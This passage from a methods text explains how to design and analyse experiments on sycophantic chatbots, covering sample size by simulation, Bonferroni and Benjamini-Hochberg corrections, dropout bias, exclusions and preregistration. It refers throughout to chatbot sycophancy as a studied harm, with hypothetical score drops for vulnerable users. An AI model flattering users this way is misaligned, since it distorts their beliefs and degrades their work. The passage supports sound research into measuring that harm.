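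Simulation can be used to set the sample size when people and tasks both vary and the outcome is a yes-or-no answer, a design that no simple formula covers. Wu and colleagues fitted a mixed model to a pilot with 57 people, replaced the estimated effects with the ones they wanted to be able to detect, and generated artificial datasets of 100 to 500 participants. At 300 participants, over 80% of the datasets gave a significant result for each main effect and for the interaction. Replacing the effects was wise, since estimates from a small pilot can be far too large. However, the target effects were also fairly large, and the one for the AI's confidence would more than double the odds that a person changes sides.

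### Several outcomes

An experiment that measures beliefs, reliance, performance and eight ratings has many chances to produce a false positive. If sycophancy had no effect on any of these outcomes, eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 34% of the time.

A study with several outcomes can name one as primary in advance and treat the rest as supporting evidence. If the outcomes matter equally, the Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three outcomes and *dz* = 0.6, this raises the required sample from 24 to about 32 participants.

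The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Bo and colleagues used for ten tests of belief change, is less strict. It aims to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results on average. The researcher ranks *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05*k*/*m*. The largest *p*-value that falls below its threshold is significant, and so are all those ranked before it. For Ryu and colleagues' four outcomes, the thresholds are .0125, .025, .0375 and .05. The three measures of open-mindedness pass easily, but responsibility fails because its *p*-value of .051 is above .05.

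Subgroup comparisons also need correction for multiple tests. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether the ordinary chatbot's effect on polarisation varied with five features of participants' AI use and attitudes. People who used AI at least weekly showed a larger reduction in polarisation (*p* = .02), while the other four *p*-values ranged from .16 to .91. Under either correction, the smallest of five *p*-values would have to be below .01, so this finding is only suggestive. The result for usage in the debugging experiment is also only suggestive.

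### Missing rounds

A paired *t*-test drops anyone who leaves after the first round, because they have no *D*ᵢ. This can bias the result if the first chatbot influenced who left.

Suppose sycophancy lowers scores by 50 points for a vulnerable third of participants and by 20 for everyone else, so the average effect is −30. Twelve people start with the high-sycophancy chatbot, and the four vulnerable ones drop out after doing badly with it. The other twelve start with the low-sycophancy chatbot, and all of them finish. Ignoring practice effects, the average effect among those who finish is −20 in the first group and −30 in the second. Weighting the two groups equally gives −25, so the experiment underestimates the harm.

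Recruiting four replacements for the same sequence would restore the balance, but those who finish would probably also be the less vulnerable ones. A mixed model can include the first-round scores of people who left. It gives the right answer if those scores and the other recorded information explain who left, but may not if people left because of frustration that nobody measured. Researchers should report dropout separately for each chatbot and position in the sequence. They can also fill in the missing scores with increasingly pessimistic values to see how bad these would have to be to change the conclusion.

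Exclusions raise the same problem when they depend on what happened after people used a chatbot. Before any task, Conlon and Schwardmann screened out the 13.6% of recruits who failed attention and comprehension questions, which can't bias the comparison of chatbots. Ryu and colleagues excluded one person for low engagement in the conversation logs, but a chatbot can make people disengage, and participants described the passive one as insincere. Wu and colleagues excluded ten people with less than 50% accuracy in fact-checking, where the AI was always right. If they scored accuracy after people had seen the AI's answers, this rule removed some of the people who rejected those answers most often.

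### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the study plan before collecting the data. Wu and colleagues did this, as did Conlon and Schwardmann, whose plan also fixed the categories for comparing tasks. A plan stops researchers from choosing, even unconsciously, the outcome or exclusion rule that gives the clearest result. With a preregistered plan for the debugging experiment, readers would also have known how usage was coded in the model.

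Here is what a plan for repeating that experiment might contain:

- **Main outcome:** the final belief score, adjusted for the score before the conversation.
- **Smallest effect of interest:** 10 points. The published standard errors imply that adjusted differences have a standard deviation of about 20, so *dz* = 0.5.
- **Sample:** 36 people who finish, nine in each of the four sequences. The calculation requires 34, and recruiting 40 allows for 10% dropout.
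- **Model:** the mixed model above, with every code written out. The main result is *β*₁, the average over both rounds.
- **Secondary analyses:** reliance and performance, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Any comparison of daily and less frequent users is exploratory.
- **Exclusions:** only for technical failures or for rules applied before the first chatbot.
- **Missing rounds:** the mixed model keeps first-round scores, and a second analysis tries pessimistic values for the missing ones.

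A one-sided test for harm would reduce the required sample from 34 people to 27, but the researcher could not then report a significant benefit. That is a real risk in this field, because most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted the wrong direction for the effect of an ordinary sycophantic chatbot.

Lakens suggests planning an early look at the data as another way to reduce the number of participants. The researcher could analyse data from the first 20 people who finish and stop if the effect is already clear. Each look adds another chance of a false positive, so with two equally spaced looks the significance threshold at each would have to be about .029 instead of .05. The plan has to specify the looks in advance, because a researcher who keeps recruiting until the result is significant will eventually get a significant result even if sycophancy has no effect.
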